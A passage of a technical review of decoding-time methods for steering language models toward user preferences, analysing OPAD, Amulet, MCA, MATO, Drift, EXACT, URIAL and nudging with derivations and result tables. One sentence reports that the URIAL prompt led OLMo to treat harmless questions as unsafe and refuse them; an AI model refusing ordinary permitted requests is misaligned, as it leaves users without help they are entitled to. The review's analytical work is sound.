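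### OPAD: Proposition 1

Zhu and colleagues want p_c to match P_data, the distribution of answers that people with the preference would want. Measuring the distance to P_data would require examples of such answers, and the method is supposed to work without any. Their substitute is to maximise KL(p_c ‖ p_0), which means moving the conditioned distribution as far as possible from the unconditioned one. They state in Proposition 1 that this serves the same purpose as minimising KL(P_data ‖ p_c).

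The first of the proposition's three conditions is that p_0 is a poor approximation of P_data. This is plausible for a request to answer like a talk show host, but much less so for general helpfulness, which instruction tuning has already taught the model. Zhu and colleagues concede that the condition may not hold for general helpfulness, and rely on a carefully written description to compensate.

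The second condition is that the description fits the wanted answers well. This depends on the user, and a vague or badly chosen description fails to meet it. The third is that p_0 gives some probability to everything that p_c does, which is always true for two runs of the same model.

Even when all three conditions hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because moving away from a bad distribution doesn't necessarily lead towards a good one, and the conditions don't limit how far to move. In the blue-sky example, suppose the ideal probabilities for a child are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, with "like" the most likely. The KL divergence of this ideal distribution from p_0 is 1.20. A distribution that puts 98% on "like" and 1% on each of the others has a KL divergence from p_0 of 2.84, so by the proposition it is better than the ideal. Taken literally, the proposition is maximised by putting all the probability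 on the least likely token under p_0, which would be the code fragment if the vocabulary included it.

The proof in the appendix is an informal argument that repeats the conditions and asserts that they guide p_c towards P_data. The proof matters little in practice, because OPAD never carries out this maximisation. It takes the log-ratio from inside the KL divergence, uses it as a reward, and adds a penalty that keeps the result near p_c, which the conditions can't do.

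### OPAD: the reward and the update

At each position, OPAD looks for the distribution p that maximises

E[ r ] − β · KL(p ‖ p_c)

This is the RLHF objective with p_c as the reference distribution, and it has the same kind of solution:

p(v) ∝ p_c(v) · exp( r(v) / β )

The reward r(v) sums two log-ratios, one for the candidate token v and one for the token just before it. Zhu and colleagues include the previous token because neighbouring tokens depend on each other.

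In the formula, however, the previous token has no effect. By the time the program chooses the next token, the previous one is fixed, so its log-ratio is the same for every candidate. If the answer so far is "Sunlight is" and the log-ratio of "is" was 0.2, then at β = 1 the formula multiplies the probabilities of "scattered", "made" and "like" by exp(0.2) alike. Rescaling them to sum to one cancels the factor. The derivation in the paper's appendix ends with the same update, so it doesn't change this. What remains is

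p(v) ∝ p_c(v) · ( p_c(v) / p_0(v) )^(1/β)

which is the strength formula with s = 1/β. Zhu and colleagues use β = 1 for general preferences and β = 2 for personal ones, so s is 1 and 0.5.

One experiment in the OPAD paper conflicts with this. It varied the number of tokens in the reward and had the judge compare OPAD's answers with those from plain prompting on the helpfulness data. According to the formula, the first two rows of the table should describe identical answers, because OPAD used greedy decoding.

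| Log-ratios in the reward | Vicuna-7B, win–lose (%) | Mistral-7B, win–lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 30.3–22.3 | 30.3–22.0 |
| Current and previous token | 35.8–23.5 | 38.3–22.3 |
| Last three tokens | 32.9–23.0 | 37.3–23.8 |
| Last four tokens | 33.1–22.8 | 35.8–25.3 |

Using a different sample of 400 questions for each row might explain the change on Vicuna, but would less easily explain the eight-point rise on Mistral. The program may therefore not follow the printed formula exactly. For example, it might give each candidate word its own log-ratio from the previous position, instead of the log-ratio of the word actually written. These log-ratios differ between candidates, so they wouldn't cancel. If the program does something like this, s = 1/β describes the published equation but only approximates the method that produced the results.

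### Results for OPAD

Zhu and colleagues tested general preferences on the HH-RLHF conversations and on a set of posts to summarise. For personal preferences, they used one set of questions to be answered in the style of a researcher, a manager, a poet or a talk show host, and a second set with eight styles such as sassy or concise. One of their baselines, Self-CD, adds a multiple of p_c − p_0 directly to the probabilities. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that OPAD won and lost; the rest were ties. GPT-4 Turbo judged the first four rows and Llama-3-70B-Instruct the last two.

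| Task and model | Against plain prompting | Against Linear Alignment | Against Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 35.8–23.5 | 30.8–29.7 | 39.8–27.0 |
| HH-RLHF, Mistral-7B | 38.3–22.3 | 25.3–25.3 | 22.0–18.5 |
| Summaries, Vicuna-7B | 34.8–26.3 | 37.3–28.0 | 33.0–25.8 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | 38.8–31.0 | 36.0–26.7 | 33.0–31.5 |
| Characters, Vicuna-7B | 56.0–7.5 | 35.5–19.5 | 39.5–35.6 |
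| Characters, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.0–15.0 | 20.0–17.5 | 31.0–21.0 |

OPAD beat plain prompting in every row. On HH-RLHF it won by 12 points with Vicuna and 16 with Mistral, and in the character tests with Vicuna it lost only 7.5% of comparisons. Its advantage over the other amplification methods was smaller and less consistent. OPAD and Linear Alignment were nearly tied on HH-RLHF, and Self-CD, a single subtraction with no derivation behind it, narrowly beat OPAD at playing characters on two smaller Llama models.

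The judges' instructions help explain the wide margin on characters. For these questions, the judge had to pick the response that better fitted the role, with no mention of whether it answered the question, which favours a method that exaggerates the role. On HH-RLHF, the judging criteria were accuracy, caution, relevance and background information, nearly the same points as in the description given to the model. Both tests reasonably measure how well OPAD follows the description, but neither can show whether the answers got worse in ways the description doesn't cover.

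Zhu and colleagues measured fluency using perplexity, which is lower when the answers are more predictable to GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. On HH-RLHF with Mistral, OPAD scored 12.5, Linear Alignment 13.1, plain prompting 14.4 and Self-CD 27.0. So OPAD's gains there didn't come with stranger text, as Self-CD's may have. Repetitive text is also predictable, though, so low perplexity isn't always a good sign. In one example, about drinking in Ireland, Linear Alignment repeats the same sentence about support groups many times. Zhu and colleagues also warn that OPAD's strict adherence to a description can make answers formulaic or rigid.

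### Amulet: many small updates for each token

In *Amulet*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a single linear update, as in Linear Alignment, is too basic to capture a user's preference. They treat each token as an online learning problem, in which a program improves a decision over many rounds. Their update uses "follow the regularised leader", an algorithm that picks whatever would have done best over all the rounds so far, with a penalty for abrupt changes.

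Call the distribution in round t q_t. The first one, q_1, is p_c. In each round, the program gives every token v a utility, which is its log-ratio under the current distribution multiplied by a constant α:

u_t(v) = α · [ log q_t(v) − log p_0(v) ]

The next distribution q_{t+1} maximises the total expected utility over all rounds so far, minus two penalties. The first is λ times the KL divergence from p_c, counted once per round. The second is 1/η times the KL divergence from q_t, where η is the learning rate. After a fixed number of rounds, the program samples a token from the final distribution and starts over for the next position.

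Each round has an exact solution, so the program needs no search:

log q_{t+1} = [ η · (u_1 + … + u_t) + ληt · log p_c + log q_t ] / (ληt + 1) + constant

None of this requires further runs of the network. The loop only rearranges log p_0 and log p_c.

### Every round of Amulet lies on the strength scale

Since the formula contains only log p_0, log p_c and earlier combinations of the two, it can't leave the line between them. To see this, suppose that every distribution up to round t has the form

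log q_t = log p_0 + k_t · (log p_c − log p_0) + constant

for some number k_t. This is true at the start, where q_1 = p_c and k_1 = 1. The utility is then α · k_t times the original log-ratio. Substituting both expressions into the update and collecting terms gives a new distribution of the same form, with

k_{t+1} = [ αη · (k_1 + … + k_t) + ληt + k_t ] / (ληt + 1)

The new k is the same for every token in the vocabulary, at every position and for every question. Amulet's final distribution is therefore given by the strength formula with s = k − 1, where s depends only on the constants and the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their update equation.

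Their main settings are α = λ = 2 and η = 10, which give these values:

| Round | k | Strength s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

With these settings, each new k is approximately 1 plus the average of all earlier ones, so k grows more and more slowly, like the logarithm of the number of rounds. This agrees with the experiments, where most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds and performance usually peaked between rounds 40 and 80, at strengths of roughly 4 to 5.

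The same recursion shows that Amulet doesn't converge with these settings. Zhang and colleagues prove that the updates approach an optimal distribution, but the proof requires 1 − ηλ − η to lie between 0 and 1. With η = 10 and λ = 2, the value is −29. When α equals λ, k rises without limit, so only the number of rounds limits the amplification. If α were 1 and λ were 2, k would settle at 2, a strength of 1. The learning rate has little effect as long as ληt is large.

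The loop is also unnecessary, because a program could calculate k once and apply the strength formula at every token with exactly the same result. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 60 rounds took 112.8 milliseconds per token and one round took 101.7, so removing the loop would save about a tenth of the time.

A strength between 4 and 5 is high, and Amulet has no plausibility cutoff. At s = 4.2, the code fragment in the blue-sky example is about as probable as "like". The wording of some published answers does suffer. Asked for a verbose answer about avoiding travel scams, Llama-3.1-8B with Amulet described the reader's worry as "intricately complex" and the task as "unwavelmable", which is not a word. Plain prompting produced an ordinary, rather long-winded introduction.

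### Results for Amulet

The main comparison covers four of the eight qualities (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting) across the four models and four sets of questions, for a total of 64 settings. ArmoRM-8B scored the answers from every method. Amulet scored highest in 75% of the settings and Linear Alignment in 20%. Beam search, which explores several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, scored highest in 3%, and plain prompting in 2%.

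The appendix repeats the test with the qualities sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex, and Amulet's lead is smaller. Amulet was best in 57.8% of these settings and Linear Alignment in 32.8%. Across both sets of 64 settings, Amulet was best about two thirds of the time.

In a count of wins, a lead of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.15. Averaging the published scores over all eight qualities and all four question sets gives a different impression.

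| Model | Plain prompting | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Both methods clearly beat plain prompting on all four models. Amulet's advantage over Linear Alignment comes almost entirely from Llama-3.1-8B, where Amulet has the best score in every setting. On the other three models, the two methods' scores are within about 0.01 of each other.

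Amulet did well more consistently when GPT-4o compared answers in pairs and chose the one that answered the question while fitting the preference better. On Gao and colleagues' personal-preference questions, GPT-4o chose Amulet over Linear Alignment in 62.2% of comparisons on Qwen2-7B, the model where Amulet's reward scores were weakest. Amulet's lowest win rate against Linear Alignment, averaged over the four qualities, was 47.6%, for Llama-2-7B-Chat on another question set, where Amulet still won more often than it lost. GPT-4o's results may differ from ArmoRM's because GPT-4o was given the preference, so its choices may reflect a strongly expressed style that ArmoRM's general rating misses.

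### Running time

All three methods need the same two forward passes per token, but the reported slowdown varies widely. Gao and colleagues ran both passes as one batch and measured a drop from 46 to 42.4 tokens per second on Vicuna. Zhu and colleagues found that the time per token doubled, from 37 to 73 milliseconds. In the *Amulet* experiments, Linear Alignment took nearly five times as long as plain prompting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised code, as plain prompting ran on a library with built-in acceleration. The differences therefore come mostly from how the methods were programmed. On hardware with room for a second sequence, amplification can be nearly as fast as ordinary decoding.

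### The methods on a common scale

Since OPAD's and Amulet's formulas differ only in the value of s, much of the difference in performance between these methods may come from how strongly each one amplifies. We can't tell from the published comparisons, because the methods ran at different strengths. None of the three papers includes the plain strength formula at a matched value of s as a baseline. The table's last column uses the three-token example without the code fragment.

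| Method and setting | Strength s | Probability of "like" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0 | 0.15 |
| OPAD, personal preferences (β = 2) | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| OPAD, general preferences (β = 1) | 1 | 0.37 |
| Amulet, 20 rounds | 3.5 | 0.92 |
| Amulet, 40 rounds | 4.2 | 0.96 |
| Amulet, 80 rounds | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Linear Alignment, if it adds the unscaled logit difference to the logits of p_c | equal to the step size | depends on the step size |
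| Linear Alignment, if it adds the scaled probability difference to the logits of p_c | no single value | 0.36 at step size 1 |

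## Several preferences at once

A user who asks why the sky is blue may want an answer that is short, accurate, friendly and suitable for a child. The simplest way to ask for all of this is to list the preferences in the prompt. Linear Alignment, OPAD and Amulet can then treat the list as one long description and amplify its effect as usual. This moves the answer towards the list as a whole, but gives the user little control over the balance between the preferences.

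### Why one prompt gives poor control

With the whole list in the prompt, each token has a single log-ratio that mixes the effects of all the preferences. Suppose "the user is a child" on its own gives "like" a log-ratio of 1.1, and "use precise scientific terms" gives it −0.9. If the effects add up, the combined log-ratio is 0.2, the same as for a word that neither preference affects much. The strength setting s can't separate the two effects because it multiplies the combined log-ratio. Raising s scales large and small effects by the same factor, so the gap between them grows.

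Luo and colleagues argue that if a program has only a single combined signal, it cannot detect that a preference is being neglected and correct the neglect. When they put four preferences in Qwen3-8B's prompt, GPT-4o's scores for the four averaged 4.19 out of 5, but the lowest score for each answer averaged 3.23. This is weak evidence of neglect, since the lowest of four uneven scores is always below their average.

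Stating weights in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues' uneven results for helpfulness and humour came from a template that told the model to attend to each preference in proportion to its weight. One likely reason is that "70% concise" has no agreed meaning and few training texts carry such a label, so the model has little basis for distinguishing it from "50% concise". However, the test covers only one pair of preferences, and the group that ran it has a competing method.

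Some preferences conflict no matter how the user words them. If someone asks for help with a crime, for example, a more helpful answer is also more harmful. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) scored answers from Phi-2, a small pretrained model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was −0.51 on the HH-RLHF conversations and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate human rankings for each quality. A decoding method can let the user choose a balance between the two qualities, but it can't remove the conflict.

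### MCA: opposite prompts for each preference

MCA (Fu et al., NAACL 2025) gives each objective two prompts. The expert prompt is meant to produce answers that score high on the objective, and the adversarial prompt is meant to produce answers that score low.

A reward model for the objective guides the writing of both instructions. The program collects four answers to a question and shows the best two to Gemini 1.0 Pro, a commercial model, as examples for writing another answer. It does the same with the worst two, then keeps the best two and worst two answers from the enlarged pool. After three rounds, it picks the two questions whose answers have the widest range of scores and asks a commercial model for an instruction that would encourage the good answers or one that would encourage the bad answers.

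In one example, about investing in an American retirement account, the best answer's helpfulness score rose from 3.44 to 6.54, and the answer became much longer. Fu and colleagues found that length and score grew more strongly correlated over the rounds, and they stopped after three rounds to limit the risk of exploiting the reward model. The finished helpfulness prompt includes instructions to go beyond basic answers and anticipate follow-up questions, so raising its weight partly means asking for longer answers.

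During decoding, MCA adds up the contrasts:

p(v) ∝ Σ_i w_i · p_i⁺(v) / p_i⁻(v)

Here p_i⁺ and p_i⁻ are the next-token distributions under the expert and adversarial prompts for objective i, and w_i is the user's weight for that objective. The plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding, with α = 0.1, first removes unlikely tokens.

On HH-RLHF, Fu and colleagues replaced the separate adversarial prompts with one that asks for minimal, dangerous and monotonous answers. The contrast for humour therefore also steers the model away from useless and unsafe answers. This makes it easier for all the scores to rise together but harder to adjust one alone.

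The formula also leaves out how probable a token was, once it has passed the cutoff. When the expert and adversarial prompts give the same probabilities, MCA as printed therefore makes the choice among the remaining tokens more random. Suppose both prompts give "scattered", "made" and "like" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The cutoff removes "like", and the other two each have a ratio of 1, so each ends up with a probability of 0.50.

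### MCA's trade-off curves

Researchers show the trade-off between two objectives by plotting one score against the other for a range of weights. The Pareto front is the set of points where no other point is better on one objective without being worse on the other. A method gives good control if its points spread along the front as the weights change, and good quality if the points on the front score high on both objectives.

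Without steering, Phi-2 scores 1.43 for helpfulness and −0.53 for harmlessness on HH-RLHF. Fu and colleagues report that MCA turns this single point into a well-spread curve of trade-offs between the two. They report similar curves for helpfulness against humour, and for Llama-2-7B. When MCA used a contrast for only one objective at a time, Phi-2's helpfulness rose to 1.76 with the helpfulness contrast, and its harmlessness rose to −0.20 with the harmlessness contrast. Llama-2-7B's harmlessness on SafeRLHF did not improve.

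Two simplified versions of MCA did worse. One replaced the detailed prompts with a single keyword for each objective, and the other combined the expert prompts without any adversarial prompt. The second version's curve lay entirely inside MCA's, which is good evidence that contrasting expert prompts with adversarial ones helps.

Fu and colleagues say MCA produces a better-spread front than earlier methods, but their curves only show each model with and without MCA, not how MCA compares with another method. The same reward models also appear to have guided the prompt-writing and graded the answers. Adding an objective such as "sassy" requires a reward model for it, which loses much of the convenience of a written description.

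The weights balance the preferences against each other but don't guarantee a minimum level of any of them. Asked how to hurt someone with an ice pick, Llama-2-7B replied "Hi there." with a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness and described an attack with 0.9 on helpfulness. Asked for a baseball player's home address, a fine-tuned Phi-2 still named his state with 0.9 on harmlessness and produced a street address with equal weights.

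### One decoding step of MATO

MATO doesn't need reward models. Before each token, it runs the reference model once without any preference to get p_0, once with each description c_k alone to get p_k, and once with all the descriptions and the user's weights to get p_all. With four preferences, each token takes six passes.

The program then computes a running reward R_k for each preference, which is the sum of the log-ratios log p_k − log p_0 of the tokens already written, times a constant β. A low total suggests that the answer so far has neglected that preference. The new weights are

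w_k = u_k · exp(−R_k/τ) / Σ_j u_j · exp(−R_j/τ)

where u_k is the weight the user chose and τ sets how closely the program keeps to it. These are the weights that minimise

Σ_k w_k · R_k + τ · KL(w ‖ u)

The first term puts weight on whichever preference is doing worst, and the second penalises departures from the user's chosen weights. This is the RLHF problem with the sign of the reward reversed and these chosen weights as the reference distribution, so its solution has the same form.

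For example, let the preferences be "the user is a child" and "use precise scientific terms", with weights of 0.5 each and τ = 1. The opening of the answer is rather technical, so the running rewards are 0.2 for the child and 1.2 for the science. The exponentials are 0.82 and 0.30. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.41 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Other settings change the result considerably:

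| User's weights (child, science) | τ | Running rewards | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 0.2, 1.2 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, 6 | 0.99, 0.01 |

As the last row shows, one preference can end up with nearly all the weight in a long answer, because the running rewards are sums and the gap between them can keep growing. Luo and colleagues tried replacing the sum with a moving average that gradually discounts early tokens. On 100 questions with Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.88 and the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.90, so the plain sum may not be the best choice.

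The rule also compares log-ratios between preferences, which may not be on the same scale. If a model is already polite, its running reward for politeness stays near zero, and MATO shifts weight to politeness as if the answer had neglected it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such offsets can affect the comparison.

Next, the program multiplies the distributions:

p′(v) ∝ p_all(v) · Π_k p_k(v)^(w_k)

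Multiplying can favour different tokens from adding, which is what MCA does. Suppose one preference makes a token 9 times as likely and the other makes it 0.2 times as likely, and both make a second token 3 times as likely. With a weight of 0.5 on each preference, adding gives 4.6 for the first token and 3 for the second. Multiplying gives 1.3 and 3, so it favours the second token, which suits both preferences.

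Finally, MATO runs Amulet's update loop for 80 rounds, starting from p′. With MATO's constants (α = 0.5, λ = 1 and η = 10), Amulet's recursion gives k = 1.93. The loop therefore has the same effect as the strength formula with p′ in place of p_c and s = 0.93, much lower than Amulet's own value of 4 to 5.

MATO also favors tokens that were already likely, a side effect that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. The exponents in p′ add up to 2, because the weights sum to 1 and p_all contributes another 1. If no description affects the next token, p′ is proportional to p_0 squared, and after the loop the result is proportional to p_0 to the power of 2.93, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to about 0.34. The probability of "scattered" then rises from 0.70 to 0.95, whereas MCA's formula would lower it to 0.50. Some of MATO's advantage may come from this more cautious choice of words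 rather than from balancing the preferences.

### MATO's results

The main test uses 945 questions from a dataset called Multifaceted, with four preferences per question. Luo and colleagues used the same questions to test plain prompting. Each table cell gives the GPT-4o score for plain prompting and then for MATO.

| Model | All four met | Average score | Lowest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
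| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.19 → 0.27 | 2.78 → 2.99 | 1.64 → 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 3.07 → 3.23 | 2.00 → 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 → 0.73 | 3.97 → 4.08 | 2.96 → 3.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 → 0.75 | 4.19 → 4.30 | 3.23 → 3.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 → 0.90 | 4.24 → 4.63 | 3.92 → 4.12 |

On the four smaller models, the lowest preference score rose more than the average, as the weight rule is designed to achieve. The gains were smaller when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, at 0.08 to 0.14 for the lowest score, and the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that met all four preferences stayed at 42%. Luo and colleagues highlight MATO's lead of 0.37 over OPAD on Llama-3.2-1B's lowest score, but its lead over Linear Alignment was only 0.14. The answers were about as useful as those from plain prompting, with GPT-4o scoring them 0.01 to 0.05 higher on the original task.

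High scores don't always mean good writing. For the sentence with the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit", MATO kept the ungrammatical string that plain prompting had produced and added a description of children cycling and resting on benches. GPT-4o's scores on the four preferences still rose from 1, 1, 1 and 3 to 4, 5, 3 and 4.

Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using Qwen3-0.6B:

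| Version | All four met | Average score | Lowest of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MATO | 0.27 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Fixed weights | 0.26 | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| No update loop | 0.24 | 2.83 | 1.83 |
| Neither | 0.21 | 2.73 | 1.62 |

With both the weight rule and the loop removed, the lowest score is about the same as for plain prompting, so giving each preference its own distribution achieves little by itself. Adding either one back recovers most of the loss. The differences are small, and it is unclear which questions they are based on. Luo and colleagues say they used a subset, yet the scores for full MATO are identical to those on all 945 questions. They also didn't test a version without p_all, which would have shown how much the implicit drop in temperature matters.

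To see how the methods cope with longer lists, they drew between 2 and 10 preferences at random for each question.

| Number of preferences | Plain prompting | MATO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.30 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.88 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.36 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 0.18 |

MATO's advantage is largest at six preferences and then shrinks. Part of the fall in both columns is probably unavoidable, because the collection includes opposites such as "concise" and "verbose", and a longer random list is more likely to contain such a pair. With only two preferences, MATO gains almost nothing on average, although a user may still want the adjustable weights.

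Changing the weights changes the answers. For a story about nuclear physics, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness produced an explanation of fission and the strong nuclear force, while 0.7 on humour produced a scientist trying to turn breakfast cereal into energy. Luo and colleagues also plotted the running rewards for expertise and accessibility while a model explained quantum entanglement with equal weights on both, and the two rewards stayed close together. This confirms that the rule balances the rewards as designed, but a reader might still find the explanation too technical.

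### Drift: learning the preferences from choices

MCA and MATO require the user to know the preferences and their weights. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift* that most people struggle to describe what they want, so their method uses each user's choices between pairs of answers instead. Drift needs 50 to 100 such choices per user, a list of about 40 attributes such as "emotional" or "concise", and a small language model with the same vocabulary as the large one.

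For each attribute, the small model computes the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under two prompts, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant" and "You are an AI assistant". The method subtracts the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's and combines these differences over all the user's choices, which gives one number per attribute. It then scales these numbers so that their squares sum to 1 and uses them as the attribute weights. Kim and colleagues call this step a quadratic program, but the weights can be calculated directly, without a search.

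One real user said they used language models only to learn languages. For this user, the differences were 1.46 for "concise", −1.19 for "old-fashioned", −1.10 for "exclamatory" and −1.09 for "proverb". If these were the only attributes, their weights would be 0.60, −0.49, −0.45 and −0.45. A negative weight steers answers away from the attribute.

To generate text, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative, and adds their effects to the large model's logits:

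z = z_large + (1/β) · Σ_i w_i · (z_i − z_0)

Here z_i and z_0 are the small model's logits with and without attribute i. The large model receives no preference description, so all the steering comes from the small model's log-ratios.

With 100 choices per user, Drift's answers beat the unsteered model's in 61% to 63% of comparisons on Llama-8B and Gemma-9B. A reward model trained on each user's full data and a GPT judge gave nearly the same figures. But the users were invented characters, and GPT-4 made their choices. For real people, Kim and colleagues measured only how well Drift predicted choices, and showed a few sample answers. They also didn't compare Drift with putting the top attributes in the large model's prompt, so the win rate doesn't show whether the logit arithmetic is worth the extra work. Steering raised the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits,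 and they recommend discarding unlikely tokens before sampling.

### EXACT: different preferences for different questions

Drift gives each user one set of weights. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, object that people want different kinds of answers to different questions. One person in their data preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying, and a single set of weights would average these preferences so that they cancel out.

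EXACT also starts from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, along with a list of 42 attributes. For each past question, it looks for three attributes that, when added to the prompt, most favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. It picks them one at a time, which takes 123 evaluations instead of the 11,480 needed to try every set of three. When a new question arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past question and adds its attributes to the prompt in a line such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". The model then answers normally. EXACT is therefore plain preference prompting with an automatically chosen description, and it uses log-probabilities only to choose the attributes.

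Yu and colleagues compared it with Drift on PRISM, a collection of real users' choices, and on human comparisons of summaries. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out choices that a method predicted correctly. For the win rates, Gemini 3 Flash received the user's past choices and compared each method's answers with the unpersonalised model's.

| Model | PRISM accuracy, Drift → EXACT | Summary accuracy, Drift → EXACT | Win rate on summary data, Drift → EXACT |
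|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 65.1 | 68.3 → 73.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.3 → 65.9 | 58.2 → 66.0 | 66.3 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 → 66.4 | 55.6 → 60.3 | 68.9 → 72.1 |

EXACT is ahead everywhere except on summaries with Qwen, where a reward model trained for each user did slightly better, at 60.8%. The PRISM users had made only about 20 choices each, and a fifth of those were used for testing, so Drift had far fewer than the 50 to 100 it is designed for. The win rates come from ten users with 15 questions each, so a three-point lead on Qwen is weak evidence of a real difference.

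Accuracy generally improved as the number of attributes rose from one to five, then levelled off. Retrieval also helped, since a version with one fixed set of attributes per user did worse on all three models. But the retrieved preferences can be based on very little evidence. For one user with eight distinct past questions, retrieval matched each of the ten test questions to one of the same two past questions.

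## Comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and therefore p_0 itself. Suppose developers train a model on answers written for children until "like" has a probability of 0.15 after "Sunlight is". The model then gives a physicist the same probabilities as a child, and developers need the old weights to undo the change. In the earlier example, a description produced the same probability of 0.15, but only for requests that included it, so undoing the change only requires leaving the description out.

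Adapters fall between fine-tuning and steering at decoding time. They are small sets of extra weights that an operator can switch on or off for each customer, but someone has to train each adapter first.

### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how far alignment training moves next-token probabilities. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. At each position, they checked how the pretrained Llama-2-7B ranked the chat model's token, given the same question and partial answer. The token was the pretrained model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. They call positions where the token ranked below third "shifted". They reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across three pairs of models, which is inconsistent with the nearly 8% implied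 by the 92.2% figure.

Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The two models' distributions also grew more alike as an answer went on.

Counting ranks can understate the change. In the blue-sky example, the description triples the probability of "like", but "scattered" stays on top, so this measure shows no change. The pretrained model is also continuing text that the chat model wrote. After "Thank you for asking! The", it will probably answer the question, whereas on its own it may repeat the question or invent new ones. Some tokens also matter far more than others. For example, an answer that opens with "Sorry" is unlikely to give the user what they asked for.

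Lin and colleagues also tried to get the effect of alignment training from a prompt alone. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of a system message and as few as three fixed example questions with answers. Each answer opens by addressing the user, lists the details and ends with a summary that includes safety warnings. With this prompt, the pretrained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on 1,000 instructions. The test measured general qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, which are the same for every user, so one fixed prompt could serve for all the questions.

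### Nudging: borrowing a tenth of the words

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, used the finding about shifted positions to build a decoding method that needs no preference description. They observed that a pretrained model tends to be uncertain at positions where its fine-tuned version would predict a different token. In one test, the top token's probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

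In this method, a large pretrained model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small fine-tuned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Family (large and small model) | Large, pretrained | Small, fine-tuned | Large, fine-tuned | Nudging |
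|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma model alone scored 6.7% and the small one 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The large model was evidently capable of most of the task but rarely did it when given an instruction alone.

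The inserted words are mostly openings and transitions, but they can also change whether an answer is correct. When Llama-2-70B was asked how many slices of apple three people had eaten, it added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With words inserted from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it started with a proposal to solve the problem step by step and reached the correct total of 6. Fine-tuning may therefore affect accuracy even if it mostly changes stylistic tokens.

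Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with the URIAL prompt. The two performed nearly equally on open-ended requests, with the prompt slightly ahead for Llama-2 and Gemma-2. On the eleven tests, nudging scored 10 to 25 points higher. The prompt led OLMo to treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them. Nudging still requires fine-tuning a much smaller model, and Fei and colleagues leave open how well it handles complex instructions or replaces newer kinds of training that improve mathematics and programming.

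### Why a larger shift is not better alignment

Zhu and colleagues measured how far OPAD and PPO training each moved the distribution from that of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the KL divergence at each token. The PPO model stayed close to the original at most positions, while OPAD moved much further, especially early in the answer. They take this as evidence that OPAD addresses gaps that RLHF may overlook.

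The plot is weak evidence for that because, as with OPAD's Proposition 1, a distribution further from the starting one isn't necessarily better. In the blue-sky example, the strength formula at s = 3 gives a distribution with a KL divergence of 2.2 from p_0, while always choosing the stray fragment of computer code would give a divergence of 9.2.

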